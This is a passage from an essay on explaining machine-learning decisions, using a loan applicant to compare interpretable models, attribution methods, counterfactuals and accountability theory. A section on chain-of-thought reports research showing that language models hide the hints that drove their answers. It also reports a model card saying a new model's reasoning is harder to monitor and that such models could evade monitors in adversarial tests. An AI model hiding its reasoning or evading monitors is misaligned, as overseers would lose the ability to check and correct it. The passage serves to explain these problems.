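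That result no longer holds, at least for small tables. In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* a transformer called TabPFN, trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, it predicts the missing values without further training. In their classification tests, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

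TabArena, a benchmark launched later that year, compared methods on 51 data sets. Its developers found that gradient boosting was still a strong contender, that ordinary neural networks had caught up when given enough time and combined in groups, and that foundation models such as TabPFN did best on small data sets. In November 2025, the company behind TabPFN reported that version 2.5 beat tuned tree-based models on TabArena and worked with up to 50,000 rows. Some researchers had worked on both TabPFN and TabArena.

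These results weaken one practical reason for keeping neural networks out of credit decisions, where 2025 evidence from large euro-area banks showed little use of them. They are less informative about readable models, because they mostly compare methods that people can't follow. TabArena did include a descendant of Caruana's additive model, which ranked below the leading boosted trees. But the size of the gap matters more to Dana's bank than the ranking, which depends on how often one method beats another. A method that always wins by a tenth of a point can finish far above its rival.

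TabPFN would also be harder to explain than the small network with 121 parameters. It reads the bank's table of past borrowers along with Dana's application each time it makes a prediction. Its parameters stay the same whether the table is about loans or pneumonia, so they contain nothing about the bank's lending.

### Images, speech and free text

Tables are easy to model partly because people have already chosen and measured the inputs. For example, someone decided that missed payments mattered, counted them and recorded the number in a column. A chest X-ray with a thousand pixels on each side has a million inputs, and no pixel means anything alone. If the patient stands slightly to the left, nearly all the pixel values change. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains for images and that the usual ways of keeping a model simple make no sense for pixels.

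Speech raises the same difficulty, since a recording is a long series of air pressure measurements. With text, a readable model can at least count words. It might sort letters to the bank by topic quite well, but it would do badly if Dana wrote that she had missed two payments because her sister, who usually handles her post, was in hospital. Counting the words "missed", "sister" and "hospital" doesn't show who was ill or why it mattered. No short list of rules or points score comes close to large neural networks at understanding such a letter.

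Rudin proposes building networks that are partly readable. She describes one that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, known as prototypes. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble prototypes from that species. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so they are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards.

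Rudin calls such networks approximately as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), who introduced the bird network, report a loss of up to 3.5 percentage points in accuracy on 200 species. They could recover this loss by combining several networks, though that gives the reader more to follow.

The prototypes leave an important step unexplained. A person can see that the network matched one throat to another, but many ordinary layers determine what counts as similar. The network might have matched the colour, the texture or the blur of the background.

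Another design, the concept bottleneck, first estimates concepts that people have names for, then bases its answer only on those estimates. Koh and colleagues (2020) tested it on knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs, and on bird photographs, using concepts such as wing colour. The knee model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, while the bird models were a few percentage points less accurate. Someone had to label the concepts in the training images first, which takes expert time, and the part of the model that detects a bone spur in the pixels is still an opaque neural network.

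Dana's bank could divide the work the same way by using a network only to read her payslip and a points score to make the decision. She couldn't follow how the network recognised the digits, but she could check whether it had read them correctly. This works when the decision depends on a few facts that people can name and verify, but less well when, for example, a radiologist cannot say exactly what makes a shadow look suspicious.

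Medical researchers Bektaş and Gönen share Rudin's view, but they also admit in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) that simple scores and rules may not be accurate enough for complex data. They point to methods between simple rules and opaque models, such as a model that predicts tumour size by weighing groups of genes that work together. That model was at least as accurate as a random forest and used far fewer measurements. A biologist can see which groups matter, though not the whole calculation.

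Rudin describes a neural network, meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays, that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on images from mobile machines. The word indicated the equipment used, not the state of the patient's lungs. She argues that an interpretable model, or even an opaque one with explanations, would have exposed the problem. But the researchers discovered it while working with an ordinary network, so the case is stronger evidence that such errors happen than that interpretable models are needed to find them.

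### Replies to Rudin

Some critics would accept Rudin's figures and still prefer the opaque model, because small gains add up. One extra percentage point of accuracy would spare Dana's bank 200 mistakes a month. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and can't explain its diagnoses, and a doctor who is wrong 15 per cent of the time but can explain every one. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. Yet among 10,000 patients, the tool would make 200 mistakes and the doctor 1,500, so choosing the doctor would mean 1,300 more mistakes.

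On present evidence, this reply is weak for credit scores and reoffending, because nothing in the FICO or Broward results resembles that example. It is much stronger for images. Rudin would add that people who can read a model often find errors in the data and end up with better predictions, as in New York. But a bank could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the result, so the accuracy gained by reading models doesn't settle which model the bank should use.

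Readable models also take skilled labour, as Rudin acknowledges. Finding the best short rule list or points score is a hard computing problem, and someone who knows the field has to choose sensible inputs. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand before a program helped him. Many organisations have nobody with the right training. Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. This is probably true if one counts the losses to everyone affected, but the bank pays the analyst, while Dana bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal. A company that charges for each prediction has even less reason to look for three simple rules, because its customers could copy them for free.

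A readable model can still be unfair. The short rule lists for Broward County don't include race, but both they and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. The CORELS paper suggests this is because the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Those records may partly reflect where the police patrol, and being able to read the rules doesn't correct for that.

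People who read the rules can see exactly what they are arguing about. A defence lawyer could ask why being a 19-year-old man should count against someone with no record. The paper claims only that its models are easier to debate, not that they are fair.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Regulators would find this hard to enforce, because someone would have to build the interpretable model to show that it exists. Her weaker proposal is that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Dana's bank would then have to publish the accuracy of both models, although it could make the black box look better by putting little effort into the interpretable one.

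## Explanations produced after the decision

If Dana's bank keeps a model that nobody can follow, it will probably add a second program to explain the model's decisions. The 2024 British survey found that financial firms most often use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Dana might learn that her missed payments added 0.20 to her estimated risk of default and her debt another 0.20. Whether she can act on those numbers depends on how the program calculates them.

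### Sharing out a prediction

The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a joint profit among partners. The partners join the business one at a time, and each gets the amount by which the profit rises when they join. Since that amount can depend on who has already joined, the rule averages it over every possible order of joining.

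In SHAP, the partners are the facts about an applicant and the profit is the model's output. Suppose two facts count against Dana: her missed payments (A) and a debt of more than €8,000 (B). The table gives her risk of default under two invented models.

| Facts present | Joint model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

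In the joint model, adding missed payments first leaves the risk at 0.10, and adding debt then raises it to 0.50, so debt is credited with the whole 0.40 increase. In the opposite order, missed payments are credited with the 0.40. Each fact therefore averages 0.20. In the additive model, each fact adds 0.20 in either order. Dana gets the same explanation from both models, with 0.20 attributed to missed payments and 0.20 to debt.

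She can't undo the missed payments, but she could use her savings to bring her debt down from €9,000 to €8,000, which removes B. Her risk would then fall to 0.10 under the joint model, but only to 0.30 under the additive model. If the bank lends to anyone with a risk below 0.25, she can't tell from the explanation whether paying off the €1,000 would get her the loan or leave her with a refusal and no savings.

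Dana's four facts can be added in 24 orders, but real models use more facts. Twenty facts have more than a million possible combinations, so the software usually tests only a sample. Most models also can't run with a blank, so the software needs something to put in place of an absent fact. SHAP uses values from other people, typically a sample of the training data, so its credits measure how far a prediction is from the average prediction.

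Even in a simple model, the credit SHAP assigns to a feature depends on the comparison group. Dana's income adds 60 points to her score at the bank. If the average applicant earns €40,000, which is worth 80 points, SHAP gives her income a credit of −20. If the bank compares her only with applicants who earn €25,000 on average, which is worth 50 points, the credit becomes +10. Both figures are correct, but someone who doesn't know the comparison group can't learn much from either.

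While SHAP divides up a total, LIME and gradients estimate how quickly the model's output changes near Dana's application. LIME makes slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a small linear formula to the results. For neural networks, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each input begins to change.

### Why the credits can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in the two-model example is general. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's credit depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated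 Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model that uses only income. Completeness then requires income's credit to equal Dana's prediction minus the average prediction. If the model's predictions change only for people who earn more than €60,000, the average changes, and so does Dana's credit, although the model treats everyone near €30,000 exactly as before. With large enough changes of this kind, a model whose predictions rise with income at Dana's level and one whose predictions fall there can give her the same credit. Someone who sees only the credit therefore can't tell whether earning more would help her.

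Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any rule for reading the credits:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest success rate on models whose output falls at that point, and specificity is its lowest success rate on models whose output rises. If a rule's sensitivity is at least 70 per cent, its specificity is at most 30 per cent, which is no better than guessing "falling" at random 70 per cent of the time.

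The result applies to models that can bend in this way, such as neural networks, but not to linear models. Nearly every explanation method gives the right answer for a linear model, but a bank that uses such a model has little need for an explanation method.

A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and used 20 examples from each to test whether the credit a method assigned to an input could predict if raising that input would increase the output more than lowering it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

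A credit of zero can mislead too. Suppose Dana's risk is 0.10 with neither fact, 0.30 with A alone, 0.50 with B alone and 0.30 with both. Adding A first raises her risk by 0.20, and adding it after B lowers her risk by 0.20, so A's credit, the average of the two, is zero. Yet when both facts are present, removing A would raise her risk from 0.30 to 0.50. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise the use of near-zero Shapley values, in a study of cancer trials, as evidence that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival.

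### What would have to change

Their alternative is to test the model directly. If Dana wants to know whether paying off €1,000 would help, the bank can rerun her application with a debt of €8,000.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, proposed counterfactual explanations, which identify a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, rather than dividing the prediction among the inputs. A bank that rejected Dana's loan application, for example, might tell her that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €3,000 higher. The bank has run the model on the application with the higher income, so the statement is true of the model whether or not anyone understands how the model works.

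An explanation of what would have changed a decision is rarely the only true one, however. Dana scored 29 points and the pass mark was 35. She would have passed with any one of these changes: €3,000 more income, €2,000 less debt, another year and a half in her job, or one fewer missed payment. Someone has to choose which to tell her, and there is no neutral way to compare €3,000 of income with €2,000 of debt. The choice could also hide something, since a bank whose model penalised Dana for her age could truthfully tell her about her income and never mention age.

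Changing one factor can also change another. If Dana finds a new employer who pays €3,000 more, she gains six points for income but loses all 16 points for her four years in the old job. Her score falls to 19. The bank's statement was correct, because it assumed everything else would stay the same, but following it as advice would leave her worse off.

Other applicants may have no route to approval. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) studies predictors that, like TabPFN, read a table of past cases each time they make a prediction. It shows that if every input has a limited range and at least one can't be changed, such as age, there may be no change some people could make to get approved. If changeable inputs such as income had no limit, everyone would have a route, but it could require something few people can do, such as raising their income to €500,000.

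The advice can also go out of date. If Dana spends a year paying off debt and the bank retrains its model during that year, the bank may still refuse her under the new model. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) addresses who should carry the burden of keeping such advice valid. The bank could remove the problem by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would have to lend to some people its newer model rates as bad risks.

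Banks also have reason to hesitate because each piece of advice reveals something about the model, as *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out. An applicant who learns that changing one fact would reverse the decision also learns that the model uses that fact. By comparing enough refusals, outsiders could work out much of the points score.

Testing a model directly, by changing its inputs and running it again, takes much more computation when there are many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it could take about 20,000 runs to find out, with over 90 per cent reliability, whether a model responds to a small change in ten pixels, assuming its output never changes too steeply. For a loan application with a few facts, a computer can try thousands of changes in seconds.

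### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen those methods give conflicting explanations. One described a loan refusal where one method indicated that a past bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while another indicated that it had counted towards approval.

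The researchers then measured how much six explanation methods disagreed, using eight models and four data sets. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the leading words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

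Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, offers a partial defence. It points out that the methods calculate different quantities, so some disagreement is to be expected, and that a disagreement is informative only when the methods share settings such as the comparison group. That is right, and it means that two conflicting explanations can both be true. But it doesn't help Dana, because the bank's letter won't mention the settings and she will read either list as the reasons for her refusal.

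More recent work finds that an explanation can change for reasons that have little to do with the applicant. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) kept the model the same and grouped people's ages into bands. The yes-or-no prediction changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases. But in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the set-up, SHAP's credits changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's credits varied more from one run to the next, even when nothing had changed.

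Replacing the model can have the same effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that different types of model can make the same predictions and still get different SHAP explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads retrained models of the same type with different random starting points and found unstable rankings of the inputs in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. They trace this to inputs that carry much the same information. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely related, so one version of a model may rely on income and the next on the ratio. Averaging the credits over at least 25 retrained models made the rankings stable, but left closely related inputs tied.

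Their preprint should be read with some caution because it misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both. But the instability itself is to be expected from Rudin's work on Rashomon sets. If many different models fit the bank's data about equally well, Dana's reasons will depend on which one the bank happened to train, even if SHAP describes each one correctly.

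### Pictures that survive a scrambled network

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the network's output. Saliency maps were also the usual method in the few FDA device summaries that described any explanation. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a shadow on a lung may reasonably take it as a sign that the network relied on the right part of the image.

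Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer or block at a time, starting from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change completely.

Plain gradient maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that uses one of the network's last layers. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients fell in between. After several blocks of the network were randomized, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the pattern of positive and negative values had lost all relation to the original.

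In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network, produced maps that looked much like those of the methods that failed. People had found these maps convincing because they outlined the object, but the maps would have outlined it even if the network had learned nothing about the object.

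*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, disputes how much the scrambling test proves, having found that the results depend on the task. In its experiments, each picture contained several objects and the networks were trained to respond to only one of them. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, so the method may be more useful than the original test implied. However, a hospital doesn't usually know which part of an X-ray should be highlighted, and it needs a method that works on images that weren't designed for the method. Developers of new methods still use the scrambling test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and passing it is best seen as a minimum requirement.

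### Explanations that hide bias

A model's owner can also make its explanations misleading on purpose. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases, some of which combine facts in ways that no real applicant does. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that an owner can exploit this to give a biased model an innocent-looking explanation. Defences exist, such as the one proposed in *SHLIME* (2025), but it is safer for a regulator who suspects discrimination to compare the decisions on real applicants from different groups, because that doesn't depend on the explanation program.

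### Language models that write the explanation

Most people find a list of signed numbers hard to read, so some developers have an LLM turn it into a paragraph. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system using 32,581 loan applications. It combined gradient boosting with a neural network, calculated each factor's contribution with both SHAP and LIME, and passed the four leading factors to a small LLM with 2.7 billion parameters. In one case they checked, the LLM wrote that three of the four factors had raised the applicant's risk when they had lowered it.

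This was a single documented case with a model that is very small by current standards, so we can't infer much from it about how often larger models make the same mistake. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which is roughly what one should expect when the credits compare each person with an average applicant. Pratama and Tseng cite this pattern as a reason to blame the credits too. Whether or not they are right, their advice to check the finished text against the numbers is sound, because the LLM may not follow the instructions in its prompt. A program can run this check in a fraction of a second.

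This check is not possible when the LLM makes the decision itself, because there are no separate numbers to compare with its reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) instead tests the reasons by changing the facts they cite. Several LLM systems read patients' records, decided who was eligible for clinical trials and gave reasons for each rejection. The experimenters then edited the records to remove the stated obstacles and asked again. If a system had rejected a patient because of poor kidney function, for example, it should have accepted the patient once the record showed healthy kidneys.

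The systems changed their decision in only 26.6 to 65.0 per cent of cases. One system's rate rose from 48.9 to 57.7 per cent when its prompt explicitly asked for the changes that would make the patient eligible.

These figures probably make the reasons look somewhat worse than they were. Another LLM had approved the edits, but a clinician who checked a sample found only about 80 per cent valid. If none of the invalid edits changed a decision, the true range would be about 33 to 81 per cent. The records were also synthetic, and the test covered only patients whom the systems had first rejected. Where a decision stayed the same, the LLM may have left out a second obstacle rather than invented the first. Either way, treating the problem named in the rejection would not get the patient into the trial.

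In the study's own system, VERDICT, an LLM translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. A conventional program then works out from these whether the patient qualifies and which facts would have to change. The reasons are therefore part of the calculation, as they would be if Dana's bank used a network only to read her payslip and left the decision to a points score. Errors can still arise in translation or when the record leaves something out. Using GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the official answer on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. Ten of these disagreements came from misread text and 31 from the way it filled in missing information. It was still more accurate than the purely LLM-based systems on the same data. This fits Rudin's view that readable decisions need not be less accurate, at least for tasks that consist of checking written requirements.

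### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent LLMs write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. This looks more promising than a justification added later, because the model can use these steps when it produces the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls the reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match the process that produced the answer.

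Researchers can't directly observe how a model reaches an answer, so they look for behaviour that doesn't fit its written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two influential approaches from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added superficial cues to prompts and found that models followed the cues but justified their answers on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer, so the written steps can't have been essential in those cases.

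*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write long chains of thought. Anthropic planted hints and counted how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. They did not always do so. A bank could run a similar test by adding a note to an application file saying that a colleague expects the customer to default. If the LLM then switches from approval to refusal but writes only about missed payments, its reasoning has left out the note that changed its decision.

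*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* tested models on ordinary questions, without planted hints, which can be criticised as artificial. Some models still gave the same answer to questions that contradicted each other, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a similar comparison that favours reasoning models, and evidence that a model's internal notes may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user. If so, a bank that sees only the answer is less able to judge how the model reached it than the company that runs the model.

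METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in a 2025 post that chains of thought may be highly informative despite such results. This is plausible for tasks that are too hard for a model to do without written steps, which may include working through a long calculation or planning a break-in to a computer system. But a model can copy a hint without writing anything down, and loan decisions are closer to that. An LLM can assess Dana from a page of facts without writing out each step, so its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to how it reached its decision than it would be for a complicated plan.

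Even for complicated plans, the guarantee may be weakening. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people or programs could monitor the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI added that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence came from tests in which it had instructed the model to do so. OpenAI had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

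These tests concern whether a monitor can catch a model misbehaving, not whether a customer gets the true reason for a refusal. But both depend on the written reasoning including what influenced the result. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reasoned entirely in numbers that people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping the reasoning readable.

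### What the explanations are good for

Attribution methods are more useful to the people who build a model than to the people affected by its decisions, because developers can treat the credit assigned to each input as a clue and have the means to investigate it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) likewise treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model.

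Suppose a new loan model relies most on a field that records whether the bank's debt collectors have called the customer. Collectors call only after a borrower stops paying, so the model will look excellent on past loans and fail on new ones. An error this large will probably stand out whichever attribution method the developer uses, even if the methods give the field somewhat different scores. To check, the developer can remove the field, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy falls sharply.

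The X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" could have been discovered in the same way. If a map highlights the corner of the image where the word is printed, a radiologist can cover the word and run the image again. The evidence comes from this second run, since the map only suggests where to look. A map that doesn't highlight the corner proves much less, because the method may have missed the word's influence.

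Ramachandram and colleagues consider after-the-fact explanations useful for audits and for reviewing past decisions, but warn that they can create unjustified confidence in an opaque model. They cite research in which lay people's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. A radiologist may therefore be most easily persuaded by a map that highlights what she would have looked at herself, even though an edge detector might produce the same map without using the model at all.

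Even Dana could benefit from a rough explanation if a clerk had mistyped her debt as €90,000, because debt would far outweigh everything else on the list and she would notice at once.

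## What accountability requires, and where opacity gets in the way

If Dana thinks the bank was wrong to refuse her loan, she can complain to the bank, take the complaint to a financial ombudsman, and finally go to court. At each stage someone has to answer for the refusal. The fourth premise of the argument from spread to risk is that nobody can do that without understanding how the model reached its output. Whether this is true depends on what answering for a decision involves.

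In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Dana's case, the actor is the bank and the forum might be the ombudsman.

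Transparency alone doesn't meet this definition. If the bank publishes its model's weights but nobody with any authority examines them, it hasn't answered to anyone. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can exist without any explanation. For example, the law may make a company pay for a fuel spill that no amount of care would have prevented. Blame is only one of the judgements a forum can reach. If a manager explains a refusal so well that the ombudsman upholds it, she has accounted for it without being blamed.

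*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) similarly separates legal liability for AI in hospitals from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. It describes an "accountability vacuum" in which laws apply but nobody has clearly taken on tasks such as monitoring and correcting an AI system.

### What each element needs

| Element | What it would take in Dana's case | Need to understand the model's inner workings |
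|---|---|---|
| Actor | A named manager who approved the model for lending | None |
| Forum | An ombudsman who can demand records and run tests | None |
| Explanation | The data, the model version, its test results and the reason for the refusal | Often, for the reason |
| Judgement | A comparison of the refusal with the law and the bank's own policy | Depends on the standard |
| Consequences | A fresh decision, compensation, a fine or withdrawal of the model | None, except to repair the model |

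Finding the actor can be the hardest step. A supplier may have built the network, a committee may have approved it, and a loan officer who can't change it may have sent the letter. Müller lists what people must do to enforce a claim over the misuse of their data: identify the responsible legal entity, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, find a court that will hear the case, and get that court to enforce its decision. Nearly all of that work would be the same if the bank used a points score. Requiring every model to have a named owner would remove some of it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* similarly advises organisations to appoint a named executive to be accountable for the risks from attackers and from the organisation's own use of AI.

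The bank can use ordinary records to show that it recorded Dana's debt correctly, which version of the model scored her, who approved that version and how often it had been wrong in tests. But if the model is a neural network, the bank can't supply the general rule that turned the four facts about her into a refusal.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) calls a decision "scrutable" if the people who have to oversee or contest it can make sense of it. He treats this as a precondition for accountability. Outsiders must be able to understand the reasons and evidence behind the decision and identify the official or institution responsible. An opaque network makes the reasons harder to understand, but it doesn't hide who chose to use it.

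Caputo's proposals for American government agencies suggest how much records can contribute to accountability. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use in official action, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A large enough change to the model would require a new procedure, and judges, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise, would check whether it had audited the system. None of this would require interpreting the model's parameters. Caputo also raises the possibility of using interpretability research to check an agency's reasoning, but sees it as more speculative.

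Long records can also become an obstacle. According to Caputo, a recent change to one number in the American air quality standards took three years and produced a 200-page preamble. A record of that length would be of little use to Dana.

How much the ombudsman needs to understand about the model depends on the legal standard she applies. If the law prohibits the bank from refusing older applicants at a much higher rate than younger ones, she can compare the rates. If it prohibits the bank from refusing an applicant because of their age, she needs to know how the model used the facts, which nobody can yet reliably establish for an LLM. The fourth premise is therefore true for some legal standards and false for others.

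A forum that can't follow a decision may defer to whoever made it. In 1984, human experts confused Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court in a case that depended partly on emissions modelling. Caputo quotes him as saying, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

No one needs to understand the model to impose a fine or order compensation, but repairing the model does require understanding it. If a regulator orders banks to stop using age, a bank with a points score can delete one weight, but a bank with a large network could not be confident that it had stopped the model from inferring age from other facts.

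### The case that opacity does harm

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning while in use can't foresee what it will do, even in principle. Holding them responsible would therefore be unfair, and the machine can't be responsible either. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

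This gap comes from unpredictability, which is different from opacity. Suppose the bank's points score recalculated its weights every night from that day's repayments. Anyone could read the new weights each morning, but one day they might lower the scores of people in new jobs for a reason nobody had foreseen. A network that the bank trains and then freezes is opaque, but the bank uses the same version it tested.

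People also answer for risks they choose to take. Dog owners can't predict when their dog will bite, but many legal systems still make them pay for the injury. Bovens's definition requires only that the bank answer for its use of the model, even if it couldn't foresee each output. So Matthias shows at most that no individual deserves blame in some cases.

Opacity can still help the bank avoid a ruling against it. To judge whether the bank took reasonable care, the ombudsman has to decide what the bank could have foreseen. The less anyone understands the model, the easier it is for the bank to say that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

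In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to stand up for themselves within institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. They need to know an institution's rules in advance so they can plan, and afterwards they need to know how it applied them so they can object. She concludes that people have a moral right to explanations of how the rules lead to an outcome and what justifies those rules, and that institutions can bear the burden of providing them.

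Her argument applies to opacity more directly than Matthias's does. Suppose Dana had been in her job for only one year because she had spent the previous three caring for her father. The points score would show that she lost 12 points for this, and she could argue that looking after a parent has no bearing on whether she repays her debts. If a network refused her, she wouldn't know whether those three years had mattered. She would have to guess which fact to argue about, or defend all of them. Many people in her position would not complain at all, so the ombudsman would never review their cases.

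Even a good explanation of her own refusal wouldn't show Dana a pattern across applicants. If the bank refused most people who had taken time off to care for relatives, a regulator could discover this by comparing thousands of files. The regulator would need access to the bank's records, but could make the comparison whatever kind of model the bank used.

### Replies from medicine and from human judgement

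Alex London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, thinks that critics of opaque AI ask for explanations that medicine often does without. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and have long used lithium to treat bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that a treatment works can be more reliable than a theory of how it works, since plausible theories have led doctors to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London wants hospitals to require careful evidence that an AI system is accurate at the task they use it for, whether or not anyone can explain its outputs.

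Judging by the public evidence, few systems meet that standard, because the FDA's summaries of AI devices often omit basic measures of accuracy. The accuracy of the first Epic Sepsis Model also varied widely between hospitals, whereas a drug is the same chemical at each one.

London's comparison is also weaker outside medicine. A patient and her doctor both want the treatment to work, but Dana and her bank want different things. A low error rate over 20,000 applications is a good reason for the bank to use the model, but not a reason for Dana to accept her refusal, especially if that refusal is one of the errors.

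Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan extended the comparison to human decisions in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). As Müller summarises their argument, we may be applying a double standard if we demand from machines a high level of explanation that humans sometimes can't reach.

Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

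Zerilli and colleagues still think that decision-makers should give reasons. When we ask a judge why she sent someone to prison, we expect her to mention his record, not describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the same kind of answer about a machine's decision, without an account of its internal machinery. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on seeing every parameter. But the bank would still have to state the reasons for the network's decision, and the available explanation methods often get those wrong.

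The reasons people give are also useful in a way that doesn't depend on their accuracy. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that people who give a reason commit themselves to a rule wider than the case in front of them. If a loan officer tells Dana that two missed payments are too many, the officer's manager can ask why she lent to someone else with two missed payments. Like the shoppers, the officer may be wrong about why she made her decision, but her manager can still hold her to what she said. An LLM can give Dana the same reason and then approve the next applicant with two missed payments, since nothing forces it to be consistent.

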